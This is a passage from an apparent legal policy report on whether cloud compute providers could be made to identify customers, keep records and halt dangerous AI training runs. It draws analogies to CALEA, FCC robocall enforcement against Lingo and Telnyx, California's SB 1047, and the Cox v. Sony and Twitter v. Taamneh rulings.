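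### Keeping records and halting work

CALEA requires carriers to be able to intercept future calls but does not require them to keep records of past ones. Records would matter more for compute, because a regulator might learn of a dangerous model only after its developer had finished training it. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping highly feasible, since providers already store billing and usage data.

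Providers can also easily cut off an entire account, and they do so regularly, but halting one workload is harder. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips, trains a model on 30,000 of them and serves the public with the rest. The provider can disconnect any machine, but the customer decides which job runs where and may move jobs between machines. Hardware readings could show which machines were probably training, but according to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

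A court could instead order the customer to stop the training and have the provider check the readings. The provider would disconnect machines only if the customer disobeyed. This would protect the public service from a provider's mistakes, but it would also give the customer some warning.

Someone would also need the legal power to order a halt to training. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that no US law explicitly required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused, and that existing powers did not cover domestic risks. Congress did not have to create a comparable power when it passed CALEA, because courts could already order wiretaps.

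### California's SB 1047

California came close to imposing some of these duties in 2024. Both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but the governor vetoed it that September, as CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records. Most of the bill concerned AI developers, but one section covered anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as machines that could train AI, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

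The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

The operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the machines for, then assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer sought that much computing power. It had to keep the internet addresses the customer logged in from and the times of access. It had to keep records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

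Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down all resources a customer was using to train or run models. The bill required developers, but not cluster operators, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. This section also did not specify who could order an operator to carry out a shutdown, although the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction over violations of the bill.

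The bill therefore covered identity, records and shutdown but not measurement. An operator had to assess what a customer intended to do, but did not have to record how much computing power the customer used. The cluster threshold also left a gap, because a cluster with half the required capacity, running at 40% of its top speed, could train a covered model in about two months without its operator having any of these duties.

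Operators could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations. The $10 million maximum was less than the daily amount Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX.

### Confidential computing and CALEA's encryption limit

Billing and hardware data cannot show what a model is learning. To check whether a customer used a particular dataset or ran a required safety test, a provider would currently need access to the customer's code or data. Providers generally promise not to look at these without permission or a legal obligation, and some services are designed to stop them from looking at all.

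Cloud companies have long encrypted stored files and data moving over networks. But a processor ordinarily has to work on unencrypted data, so the data is exposed during computation. Confidential computing runs the computation in a protected area of the hardware that even the company running the machine cannot access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it.

A provider that offers confidential computing is like a carrier that sells encryption but does not hold the key. If lawmakers copied CALEA's limit on decryption, the provider would not have to decrypt the customer's work. It could still report how many chips the customer used and for how long, much as a carrier can report the numbers a suspect called even if it cannot decrypt the conversation.

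A carrier can transmit encrypted messages without anything on its network decrypting them, whereas a compute provider owns the hardware that processes the data. Lawmakers could therefore try to require hardware with a backdoor. CALEA's separate rule against dictating network design would prevent this if lawmakers copied it too.

Confidential computing could also help a regulator, because the hardware can produce a signed statement about a computation without revealing anything else. A developer might then prove that it ran a safety test while keeping its model secret. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. If the methods work, customers could choose to prove a specific fact instead of letting an inspector see their files.

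### Constitutional limits

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that Congress could probably make providers report usage figures, but that forced decryption would raise serious constitutional problems.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that it does not protect the phone numbers people dial, because callers give those numbers to the phone company voluntarily. Lu thinks the same reasoning covers how much computing power a customer buys and when, but that encrypted files deserve more protection because the customer has deliberately hidden them even from the provider.

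The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which had never given anyone Fourth Amendment protection. Lu replies that nobody can guess a modern encryption key, and that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to how much people's digital records reveal about them.

The line between usage and content is less clear for detailed hardware readings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered the design of AI models from physical signals. A court might see such readings as closer to a conversation than to a phone number. Regulators could reduce this risk by collecting only coarse readings, since Rahman and Tajdari needed just one per second.

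A law that made providers search customers' files could also raise a Fourth Amendment problem. Companies must report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but federal law does not make them search for such images. Several courts have therefore held that companies that search voluntarily are not acting for the government. Lu argues that if a law compelled providers to inspect training data, they might become government agents and have to obey the Fourth Amendment themselves.

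Lu's Fourth Amendment argument is strongest against routine inspection without a warrant. A law modeled closely on CALEA would avoid much of this difficulty because the government would need a judge's approval before seeing a customer's files.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak, as well as to silence them. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if doing so is not too burdensome. Lu thinks the size and date of a training run would qualify, but a provider's opinion about whether a model could help criminals might not. A conclusion that software draws from power readings, such as that a customer is "probably training", falls somewhere between. The provider could avoid giving an opinion by sending the agency the readings and letting it draw the conclusion.

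Lu also argues that making a company write decryption software is compelled speech, because it would force the company to contradict its public privacy promises. Apple fought a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the question. Lu adds that a way into every customer's files would give the government much more access than it needs to find the few who are training dangerous models.

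The speech argument is weaker than the privacy one. Some scholars reply that code that only operates a machine is not protected speech. Since 1994, CALEA has required carriers to build intercept systems, which depend on software, so Lu's reasoning could call much of that law into question. Lu would treat cloud encryption differently because it expresses the companies' public commitment to privacy. But a company should not be able to escape a technical rule just by advertising that it opposes the rule.

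### Standards, costs and intruders

SB 1047 had no equivalent of CALEA's technical standards and safe harbor. It required cluster operators only to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as NIST. A compute law would need firmer standards, because a regulator could add providers' usage figures together only if they all measured usage the same way.

If industry alone set the standard, the largest cloud companies, which also build AI models, could write rules that suited their own models. Publishing every detail would also be risky, because Rahman and Tajdari's software did worst against people who had studied it. NIST could publish the required accuracy and test each provider's software privately. The tests would have to change as chips and training methods change, so a safe harbor should expire unless the provider passes again.

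Measuring usage should cost large providers little, because they already collect most of the data. Outside probes and permanent inspectors would cost more. Congress could follow CALEA by paying to modify existing data centers and requiring providers to pay for equipment in new ones. Heim and colleagues warn that compliance costs could keep smaller companies out of the market, which is a reason to exempt providers that cannot support very large training runs.

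An intruder who reached the usage records could learn which companies were training large models, how big the runs were, and which customers the government was investigating. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a foreign government. After Salt Typhoon, lawmakers should assume such hackers would target any system built for official inquiries.

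An intruder who gained the power to halt workloads could sabotage a company's training or shut down services that the public relies on, a danger that wiretaps do not create. Providers can already cut off customers, but a direct government connection to that power would give hackers another way to reach it. Lawmakers could require one of the provider's own employees to carry out each halt, as CALEA does for wiretaps.

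A built-in way around customers' encryption would be the most dangerous requirement in a compute law, because an intruder could use it to steal the models. It is also the requirement regulators need least, since they can measure the size of a training run without it.

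## Robocalls: making phone companies answer for their customers' calls

A robocall is an automatically dialed call that usually plays a recorded message. Schools and pharmacies use robocalls lawfully, but scammers also use them to reach thousands of people cheaply, often from abroad and with a false number. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an estimate that calling scams cost victims $850 million a year. To reduce these calls, the FCC has required phone companies to check who their customers are and to refuse traffic from other phone companies that break the rules.

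### From carrying calls to blocking them

The FCC long treated blocking calls as an unreasonable practice under section 201, because carriers had a duty to carry them. In 2007, its staff ruled that long-distance companies could not block calls to certain rural numbers just because the local phone companies there charged high fees to complete them.

The FCC gradually reversed this policy as robocalls increased. In 2015 it told phone companies they could offer blocking to customers who wanted it. Two years later it let them block calls on their own initiative if the displayed number could not be real, such as an unassigned number. In 2019 it let them turn on blocking by default, as long as customers could opt out. It then protected companies from liability for mistakenly blocking legitimate calls if they had used reasonable methods.

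In December 2020, the FCC turned permission into a duty by ordering providers to act against illegal traffic it had notified them about and to keep their own customers from making illegal calls. Since 2025, it has also required them to block calls that appear to come from certain numbers that never place calls, such as the number of a government hotline that only receives them.

The FCC now cites section 201 as one source of its power to make carriers screen customers. Blocking calls was once an unreasonable practice, but blocking robocalls is now reasonable and sometimes required. For internet phone companies that may not be common carriers, the FCC relies on its separate authority over US phone numbers.

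### Tracing a call to its source

Suppose a swindler abroad opens an account with a small internet phone company and calls a retiree in Ohio, so that her caller ID shows her bank's number. The small company, known as the originating provider, hands the call to a wholesale carrier, which may pass it to another before the retiree's phone company delivers it. That last company has no dealings with the swindler and normally knows only which company handed it the call.

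Signed caller identity gives the retiree's phone company more information about a call. In 2019 Congress told the FCC to make phone companies adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021, with extensions for some. The originating provider attaches a digital signature to each call, with one of three levels of attestation. At the highest level, the provider vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the displayed number. At the middle level, it vouches only that it knows the customer. At the lowest, it identifies only where the call entered its network. The retiree's phone company can check that nobody altered the signature on the way.

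An honest provider would not give the swindler's call the highest level, because the bank's number is not his. But a careless or dishonest provider might, and older equipment that does not use internet technology may lose the signature. The system also does not detect fraud itself, so a swindler who calls from a number he has properly rented can get the highest level too.

Investigators can also trace a call back to its source, which is called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom and registered by the FCC, first asks the company that delivered the call which company handed it over. It then asks each earlier company the same question until it reaches the originating provider and its customer. Every provider must answer within 24 hours, whether the request comes from this group, the FCC or the police. One company that ignores the request can end the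 search, so the FCC needs a way to punish providers that don't respond.

### Exclusion from the network

That punishment depends on the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list that the FCC opened in 2021. A phone company must be on the list before other providers may accept calls directly from it. To join, it must identify itself, describe how it prevents illegal calls, and certify under penalty of perjury that it will answer tracebacks on time. The list had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

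Removal, as the FCC's *Order* (2026) of August 27 describes it, has five steps:

1. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau tells the company what is wrong with its filing and lets it fix the problem.
2. If it does not, the bureau publishes an order giving it 14 days to fix the problem or explain itself.
3. If it still does neither, the bureau removes it from the database.
4. All other providers must stop accepting calls directly from it, except emergency calls. They usually have two business days.
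5. The company cannot file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) that removal from the database "effectively" disconnects a company from the US phone network. The company keeps its equipment and customers, but their calls no longer reach anyone on another network unless the company finds a way around the ban.

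The procedure can take more than a year. The August order concerned nine companies that had each ignored several tracebacks. The bureau first notified them on September 29, 2025, and gave them 14 days to respond, but it published the order only eleven months later. It removed eight of them from the database on November 13, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, had sent one of the eight, Advantage Investors, a warning letter 15 months earlier. Throughout those 15 months, the database still listed the company as one whose calls others could accept.

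The FCC had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, nearly all of them in two batches in August 2025. One batch contained over 1,200 companies and the other 185. The 185 had not updated their filings by a deadline in February 2024, according to tlp.law's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). The FCC's Enforcement Bureau said it also suspected many of them of transmitting illegal calls or ignoring tracebacks. The total is a poor measure of how many bad companies the FCC has caught, because companies that only failed to update a filing received the same penalty as companies that served scammers.

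The certification makes it easier to remove a company that will not cooperate. In March 2026 the FCC removed a provider called Belthrough for breaking its promise to help with investigations, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The FCC did not have to prove that Belthrough knew its customers were swindlers.

### Lingo and the fake Biden calls

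Tracing and exclusion mostly work after illegal calls have started. To stop the calls earlier, the FCC requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers. Since 2020 it has let providers choose the measures, as long as these have "the effect of actually restricting" illegal calls.

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls, which displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic Party leader. Lingo Telecom put the calls on the network and gave them the highest attestation, although the caller had no right to use the number.

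The FCC blamed Lingo's failure to use reasonable customer checks, but charged it with breaking the rule on signatures rather than the rule on knowing customers. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August. The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million.

The settlement set out specific checks, which the general rule had not. Lingo agreed to collect each business customer's legal name, place of formation, physical address, phone number and tax or registration number, with records to support most of them. It also had to find out what the customer sold and confirm that the business existed, for example by looking at its website or shop front. These terms bound only Lingo, but other companies could see from them what the FCC considered adequate.

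### Telnyx and the calls to FCC staff

A few weeks after the Biden calls, someone opened two accounts at Telnyx, an internet phone company, using the name MarioCop. On February 6 and 7, 2024, the accounts placed 1,797 calls with a recorded message from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team". More than a dozen FCC staff and some of their relatives received the calls. A caller told one person who responded that they had to pay $1,000 in Google gift cards or go to jail.

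Telnyx had collected a name, an email address, a physical address and an internet address for each account, but had not verified them. According to Wiley Rein's *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), the FCC thought Telnyx should have noticed that the physical address was a Sheraton hotel in Canada while the internet addresses were in Britain. A new customer could start making hundreds of calls by inventing a name and address and paying for an email account.

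Telnyx flagged one of the two accounts during a routine review of new users. Telnyx (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that it blocked both within 17 hours of the first call and reported the incident to the FCC itself. A year later, the FCC proposed a fine of $4,492,500, its first under its rule that carriers must know their customers. The rule had no standard penalty, so the FCC used the $2,500 per call that it fines companies for accepting traffic from an unlisted company.

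Telnyx replied that the FCC was demanding perfection when the rule required only reasonable steps. Casem's *In its response, Telnyx pushes for FCC to rescind unfair proposed enforcement* added that only 1,117 of the calls had connected. Counting only those would reduce the fine to about $2.8 million. Another law firm, Roth Jackson, objected in its commentary *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced* that Telnyx had failed to check one or two customers, not 1,797, and that the FCC had calculated Lingo's penalty at $1,000 per call.

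The FCC has the better argument on whether Telnyx broke the rule. A provider that asks for an address and does not notice that it is a hotel in the wrong country has learned little about its customer, and Telnyx could have checked the address in minutes. The objection to the size of the fine is stronger. The FCC said it could probably have found a violation for every customer that Telnyx had signed up in the same way, so the violation was in how Telnyx checked its customers. But the fine depended on how many calls two of those customers placed before Telnyx caught them. If they had placed ten calls, the fine for the same carelessness would have been $25,000.

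Self-reporting did not help Telnyx much. The FCC considered raising the fine because the calls were so harmful, and Telnyx's prompt disclosure helped persuade the agency not to. Devine, Bagg and Smith warned other phone companies in *Client Advisory* that Telnyx's fast blocking did not excuse its original failure. A provider that finds a similar problem may conclude that it is safer to close the account and say nothing.

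By February 2026, the FCC had still not decided whether Telnyx had to pay. Telnyx had by then lost customers and spent about a year suspended from the Industry Traceback Group, which later reinstated it. The FCC had also listed Telnyx among "bad actors" in a proposal on phone numbers and had refused to remove the reference.

### The 2026 proposals

All three FCC commissioners voted for the April 30, 2026, proposal on customer checks, according to a news release from the FCC (2026). It is partly a set of questions, so the final rules could differ. The main possibilities are:

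| | Every new or renewing customer | Additional requirements for high-volume customers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government ID number, another phone number | Intended use, internet address from which calls will come |
| Verification | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, outside records of the address, evidence of a real business |

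These checks are modeled on those in banking. US banks must collect a customer's name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth. But a bank may verify these within a reasonable time after opening the account, whereas a phone company might have to verify them before the customer makes any calls. The difference makes sense because a scammer can do most of the damage on the first day, as happened with the MarioCop accounts.

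The FCC listed warning signs that should lead to closer checks, including a virtual office, a newly created website and payment in cryptocurrency. It also asked whether a provider should check a customer again when the customer's traffic changes, for example when a dormant account suddenly places many calls. That would extend the duty beyond opening the account to monitoring how the customer uses it.

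Providers would keep the records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the time the government has to bring some robocall cases. This would help investigators but also create large stores of identity documents at thousands of companies, some of them small. The FCC asked how providers should protect those documents.

The proposed base penalty is $2,500 per call, the amount the FCC used against Telnyx. The FCC argues that a fine per customer would be the same whether the customer placed ten illegal calls or a million. As an alternative to detailed requirements, it asked about a safe harbor for providers that follow basic guidance, hire an accredited company to check identities, or use effective AI systems to detect bad customers. The last option could revive the dispute over Telnyx, because if "effective" means that the system must have stopped the illegal calls, a provider whose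 system missed them would need the safe harbor but not qualify for it this way.

In May the FCC proposed new duties for companies further along the chain. A provider must already take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls are not using it to carry a lot of illegal traffic. Under the proposal, it would also have to collect and verify information about those companies, check whether they follow certain FCC rules, monitor their traffic, and cut off any company that is a likely source of illegal calls. The FCC already fines providers over the companies they accept calls from. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026), released in April, proposed a $4.5 million penalty for Voxbeam, which had apparently passed on calls displaying US numbers from a foreign provider that was not in the database.

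In July, the FCC proposed strengthening the database, acknowledging that bad companies could enter it or re-enter after removal. It suggested stricter filing requirements, audits, and new ways to remove companies and keep them out. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported in November that the attorneys general of nearly every state had sent suggestions.

The FCC did adopt final rules on a related subject on November 19, 2026. Internet phone companies that want to get US numbers directly, rather than through another carrier, need new national security certifications and face a stricter approval process, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The rules also cover companies that already have permission. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reported that the FCC also barred several Chinese telecom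 companies from direct access. But the FCC appears not to have adopted final versions of the April, May or July proposals by early December, so the general rule of 2020 still applies.

### Fines after *FCC v. AT&T*

The Supreme Court has made FCC fines easier to challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury. Phone companies argued that FCC fines violated the same right. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington agreed and voted against the Telnyx fine for that reason.

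The Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on June 4, 2026, in a case about fines for mishandling customers' location data. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that an FCC fine does not bind anyone. A company can refuse to pay. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the case again before a jury that owes no deference to the FCC. Until the department wins, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

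A company can instead pay and appeal, but it then gets no jury, and the appeals court defers to the FCC's view of the facts. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and instead wait for the Justice Department to sue. The department might decide that some cases are not worth a trial, especially those against small companies with little money.

Under the ruling, if the FCC makes its fine final, Telnyx can ignore it and may never have to pay. But the Court gave little weight to the carriers' complaint about reputational damage, which Telnyx says it has already suffered. Telnyx also objected to a new requirement that companies holding phone numbers report whether they have been under investigation. It is unclear whether the ban on using unpaid fines against a company would prevent the FCC from using that answer.

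Removal from the database, by contrast, takes effect within days and does not require a Justice Department lawsuit. After *AT&T*, the FCC therefore has more reason to exclude a company than to fine it, even though exclusion can destroy a business that might survive a fine.

### Whether illegal calls have fallen

Complaints suggest some improvement. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national Do Not Call list, fell from about 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to about 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024. The decline began while providers were adopting signed caller identity and the FCC was opening its database.

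Complaints are an imperfect measure, because people may stop complaining once they no longer expect the government to help or no longer answer unknown numbers. Phone companies and phone makers also improved their own call filters in these years, so the FCC's rules may account for only part of the improvement. The figures predate the mass removals of 2025, so they cannot show whether exclusion works.

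Illegal robocalls are still a large problem. Law360 reported in November 2026 that there were billions a month, and the FCC said in April that it still received more complaints about illegal calls than about anything else. The rules seem to have made illegal calling harder without coming close to stopping it. That is weak support for the FCC's claim that screening customers is the most effective method.

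### Process and result in a compute law

Lawmakers who wanted compute providers to answer for their customers would have to choose between a duty of process and a duty of result. A duty of process would require certain checks, and a provider that made them would not be at fault if a customer fooled it and trained an illegal model. Under a duty of result, the provider would still be at fault because the training happened on its machines. The FCC's rule combines the two duties, and the Telnyx case shows how much confusion that causes.

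A duty of result lets the provider choose whatever checks work best and change them when customers learn to evade them. It also avoids the need for a published list of checks, which swindlers could use to learn what to forge. Phone companies can learn from a duty of result because illegal calls are common. A provider that gets many tracebacks knows that its screening is poor and can fix it before fines ruin the company.

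Illegal training runs would be much rarer than illegal robocalls. A compute provider might go years without one and not learn whether its checks work. A single failure could then cause more harm than the company could pay for, so a duty of process suits compute better. The law would need to specify the checks, as Lingo's settlement did, and an agency would need to test providers with fake applications instead of waiting for a disaster.

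The penalty would also need a new unit. A training run is a single event, so a fine per run would be too small for the largest runs and perhaps ruinous for the smallest. A fine set as a multiple of the rent would grow with the computing power the provider had supplied without checking, and it would match the provider's carelessness better than the FCC's count of calls does. Lawmakers could reduce the fine sharply for providers that report their own mistakes, since a regulator would have few other ways to learn of an illegal run early.

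### Resellers, exclusion and small providers

Compute often passes through resellers, as calls pass through wholesale carriers. A rule modeled on telephone law would require the reseller to check the AI developer it rents to. The cloud company would have to check the reseller, and cut it off if it kept serving illegal customers. Each company would be responsible for its direct customers and would not have to investigate anyone further down the chain.

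Such a rule would fail if phone companies could rely on each other's identity checks. An industry group asked the FCC in April 2026 to allow this, but the FCC declined because it thought the exception would create a loophole and be as hard to follow as doing the checks. A cloud company that relied on a reseller's checks could have the same problem if the reseller approved everyone.

Traceback might work better for compute than for calls. A robocall is over long before investigators find its source, whereas a large training run lasts for weeks. If each reseller had to name its customer within 24 hours, a regulator could trace a run through several resellers and still have time to stop it.

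Exclusion would be harder to apply to compute providers. A phone company needs other companies to deliver its calls, so the FCC can disable it by ordering them to refuse those calls. A compute provider can finish a training run on its own machines, so removing it from an official list would have an effect only if the law also required others, such as its customers, chip sellers or landlord, to stop dealing with it. A regulator could more easily exclude the customer, by ordering every provider to refuse a developer that had broken the law.

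Exclusion is also harder to use against large companies. The companies that the FCC removed in November 2026, such as MMN Tech and Alpha Stream, were small enough that most people would not notice their absence. Removing Amazon or Microsoft from a list of approved providers would cut off hospitals, banks and much of the government, so neither company would believe the threat. Regulators would need fines or court orders for the largest providers, and after *AT&T* an agency's fine would have little effect until the government was ready to go to trial.

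Small phone companies complain that detailed checks cost them more per customer than they cost a national carrier, and the FCC has asked whether to give them more time or lighter rules. Small companies can still do harm, because even one with little equipment can put a huge number of calls on the network. A fine of $2,500 per illegal call would total $25 million for 10,000 calls, enough to close many of these companies.

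Exempting small compute providers from duties aimed at the largest training runs would be safer than exempting them from duties aimed at inference. A provider with a few hundred chips cannot host such a training run, but a criminal may need only a few rented chips to run a finished model that writes convincing scam calls.

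## Cox v. Sony and the liability of US service providers

The FCC can fine a phone company over a customer's calls because an FCC rule covers them. Where no such rule exists, a person injured by a company's customer must rely on general liability doctrines, many of them developed by judges, to hold the company liable. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed one of these doctrines in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It held that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for its subscribers' music piracy even if it knew about the piracy and kept serving them.

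### Liability for someone else's wrong

People are normally liable only for their own wrongs, but copyright law has two exceptions. Vicarious liability applies to a company that can supervise the wrongdoer and profits directly from the wrong, even without knowing about it. Courts have used it against the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians performed songs without permission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The other exception, contributory infringement, depends on what the company knew or intended. For about 50 years, appeals courts applied it to anyone who knew of an infringement and "materially" contributed to it.

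The Supreme Court had set limits on contributory infringement in two earlier technology cases. In 1984 it ruled that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some people used to copy films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. That software had lawful uses too, but Grokster had promoted it to former users of Napster, an earlier service known for piracy.

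### The safe harbors in section 512

In 1998, Congress protected internet companies from some of this liability through section 512 of the copyright statute. The section's conditions for conduits, such as internet access providers, differ from those for services that store users' material, such as YouTube. EU law makes a similar distinction.

Both kinds of company must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". A storage service must also remove material promptly once it knows of a specific infringement or receives a proper notice. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Neither kind of company has to monitor its users.

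A conduit has no duty to remove material because it has nothing to remove. YouTube can watch a film that a studio complains about and take it down, but if the studio complains that a Cox subscriber sent someone the film last week, Cox has no copy to check or delete.

### The notices and the $1 billion verdict

Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to look for piracy. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' internet addresses, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Cox's 13-step policy began with polite warnings and ended with termination. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. An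 appeals court had already ruled in another case that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out its termination policy.

A Virginia jury found Cox liable on both theories and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, about $1 billion in all. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the vicarious finding because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. But it upheld the contributory finding, reasoning that Cox had kept serving particular accounts that it expected to infringe again.

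All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider *induced* infringement by actively encouraging it, or sold a service *tailored* to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Cox did neither, because it had discouraged piracy, however weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

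Ochoa, a law professor, thinks Thomas overlooked a difference between products and services. Sony had no further dealings with people who bought its video recorders and could not tell which of them would break the law. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could end it once it learned what they were doing.

Two other law professors, Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson, offer the best defense of the result. They ask whether a provider can stop the illegal use without harming lawful uses. YouTube can do this by deleting a single video. Cox cannot tell a pirated song from a lawful one in transit, so it can only disconnect the household. Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, finds this test persuasive but points out that the Court did not state it. A later court could therefore apply the two-part rule even to a provider that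 could easily stop the illegal use.

### Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to limiting contributory liability to two theories. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, a common-law doctrine that applies to people who help a wrongdoer and intend the wrong to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow.

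In her view, Cox did not know enough to support that inference. More piracy might be nearly certain after three notices about one house, but Cox would not know whether the pirate was a parent, a child or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about connections it sold to hospitals, university housing and smaller internet providers.

A compute provider that rents thousands of GPUs to one company usually knows more about its customer than Cox did. If an agency showed that the company was training an illegal model, the provider could not plausibly argue that someone other than its customer might be responsible. But a provider that sells through a reseller would be in much the same position as Cox was when it sold service to smaller internet providers.

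Sotomayor also objected that, under the majority's rule, an internet provider could knowingly connect a customer who announced a plan to pirate music, without being liable. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this and say the same is true of a power company or a shop that sells network cables. Their answer is reasonable for piracy but much less reassuring if the customer announces a plan to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the harm could be much greater.

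### What is left of the safe harbors

Sotomayor warned that the ruling made the safe harbors in section 512 obsolete, since internet providers now had little liability to be protected from. The majority replied that section 512 only offers defenses and does not make anyone liable. Cotropia and Gibson add that Congress wanted to protect internet companies while courts worked out the law, and did not mean the section to define liability.

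Sotomayor seems to be right about the ruling's practical effect on conduits, even if the majority is right about the statute. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that plaintiffs had already dropped similar cases against other internet providers by the time RCN asked a court to dismiss the major record labels' suit against it. A provider that no longer fears such suits has little legal reason to disconnect repeat infringers.

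The safe harbors are still useful to companies that store files. These companies may be directly liable for copies on their own servers or vicariously liable for their users' copies, and neither kind of liability requires intent. Ochoa therefore expects them to keep responding to notices. But after *Cox*, Google dropped a safe harbor defense in a lawsuit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reported that this ended the publishers' attempt to see copyright notices that other people had sent to Google.

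### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The Supreme Court had already taken a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They relied on a federal statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets certain terrorist acts by knowingly providing substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew Islamic State used their services to recruit members and raise money, but did too little to stop it.

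The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and the companies had treated the Islamic State much as they treated their billions of other users. The relatives also had not identified any duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal purposes. The Court compared the companies to phone and email providers, which do not normally become accomplices when criminals use their services.

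But the Court said a company that gives more direct and substantial help might be liable on weaker proof of intent. This matters for large compute contracts because a provider's engineers may spend months designing a data center with an AI company, whereas a student who rents one GPU by self-service gets no more attention than a Twitter user. If the AI company uses the machines for something illegal, *Taamneh* protects the provider less than it would protect one that had rented out a few standard machines.

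### Section 230 and trained models

Section 230 would block some claims before a court reached these questions, because it prevents plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It probably also protects the cloud company that hosts a website where a user posts a libel. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so Cox could not use it as a defense.

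One reason a claim about a trained model may fall outside section 230 is that the section covers only information provided by someone else. When a chatbot makes up a libelous statement, its developer may be partly responsible for creating it. A compute provider has a better defense, because the developer's model produced the statement and the provider only supplied the machines.

The other reason is that a claim may be about the provider renting out machines rather than about anything it published. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the company that rented out the machines used to train the model. A court could protect a compute provider from a claim over a chatbot's libel but allow a claim like the hospital's, that the provider carelessly helped someone build a dangerous model.

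### Renting out ordinary GPUs

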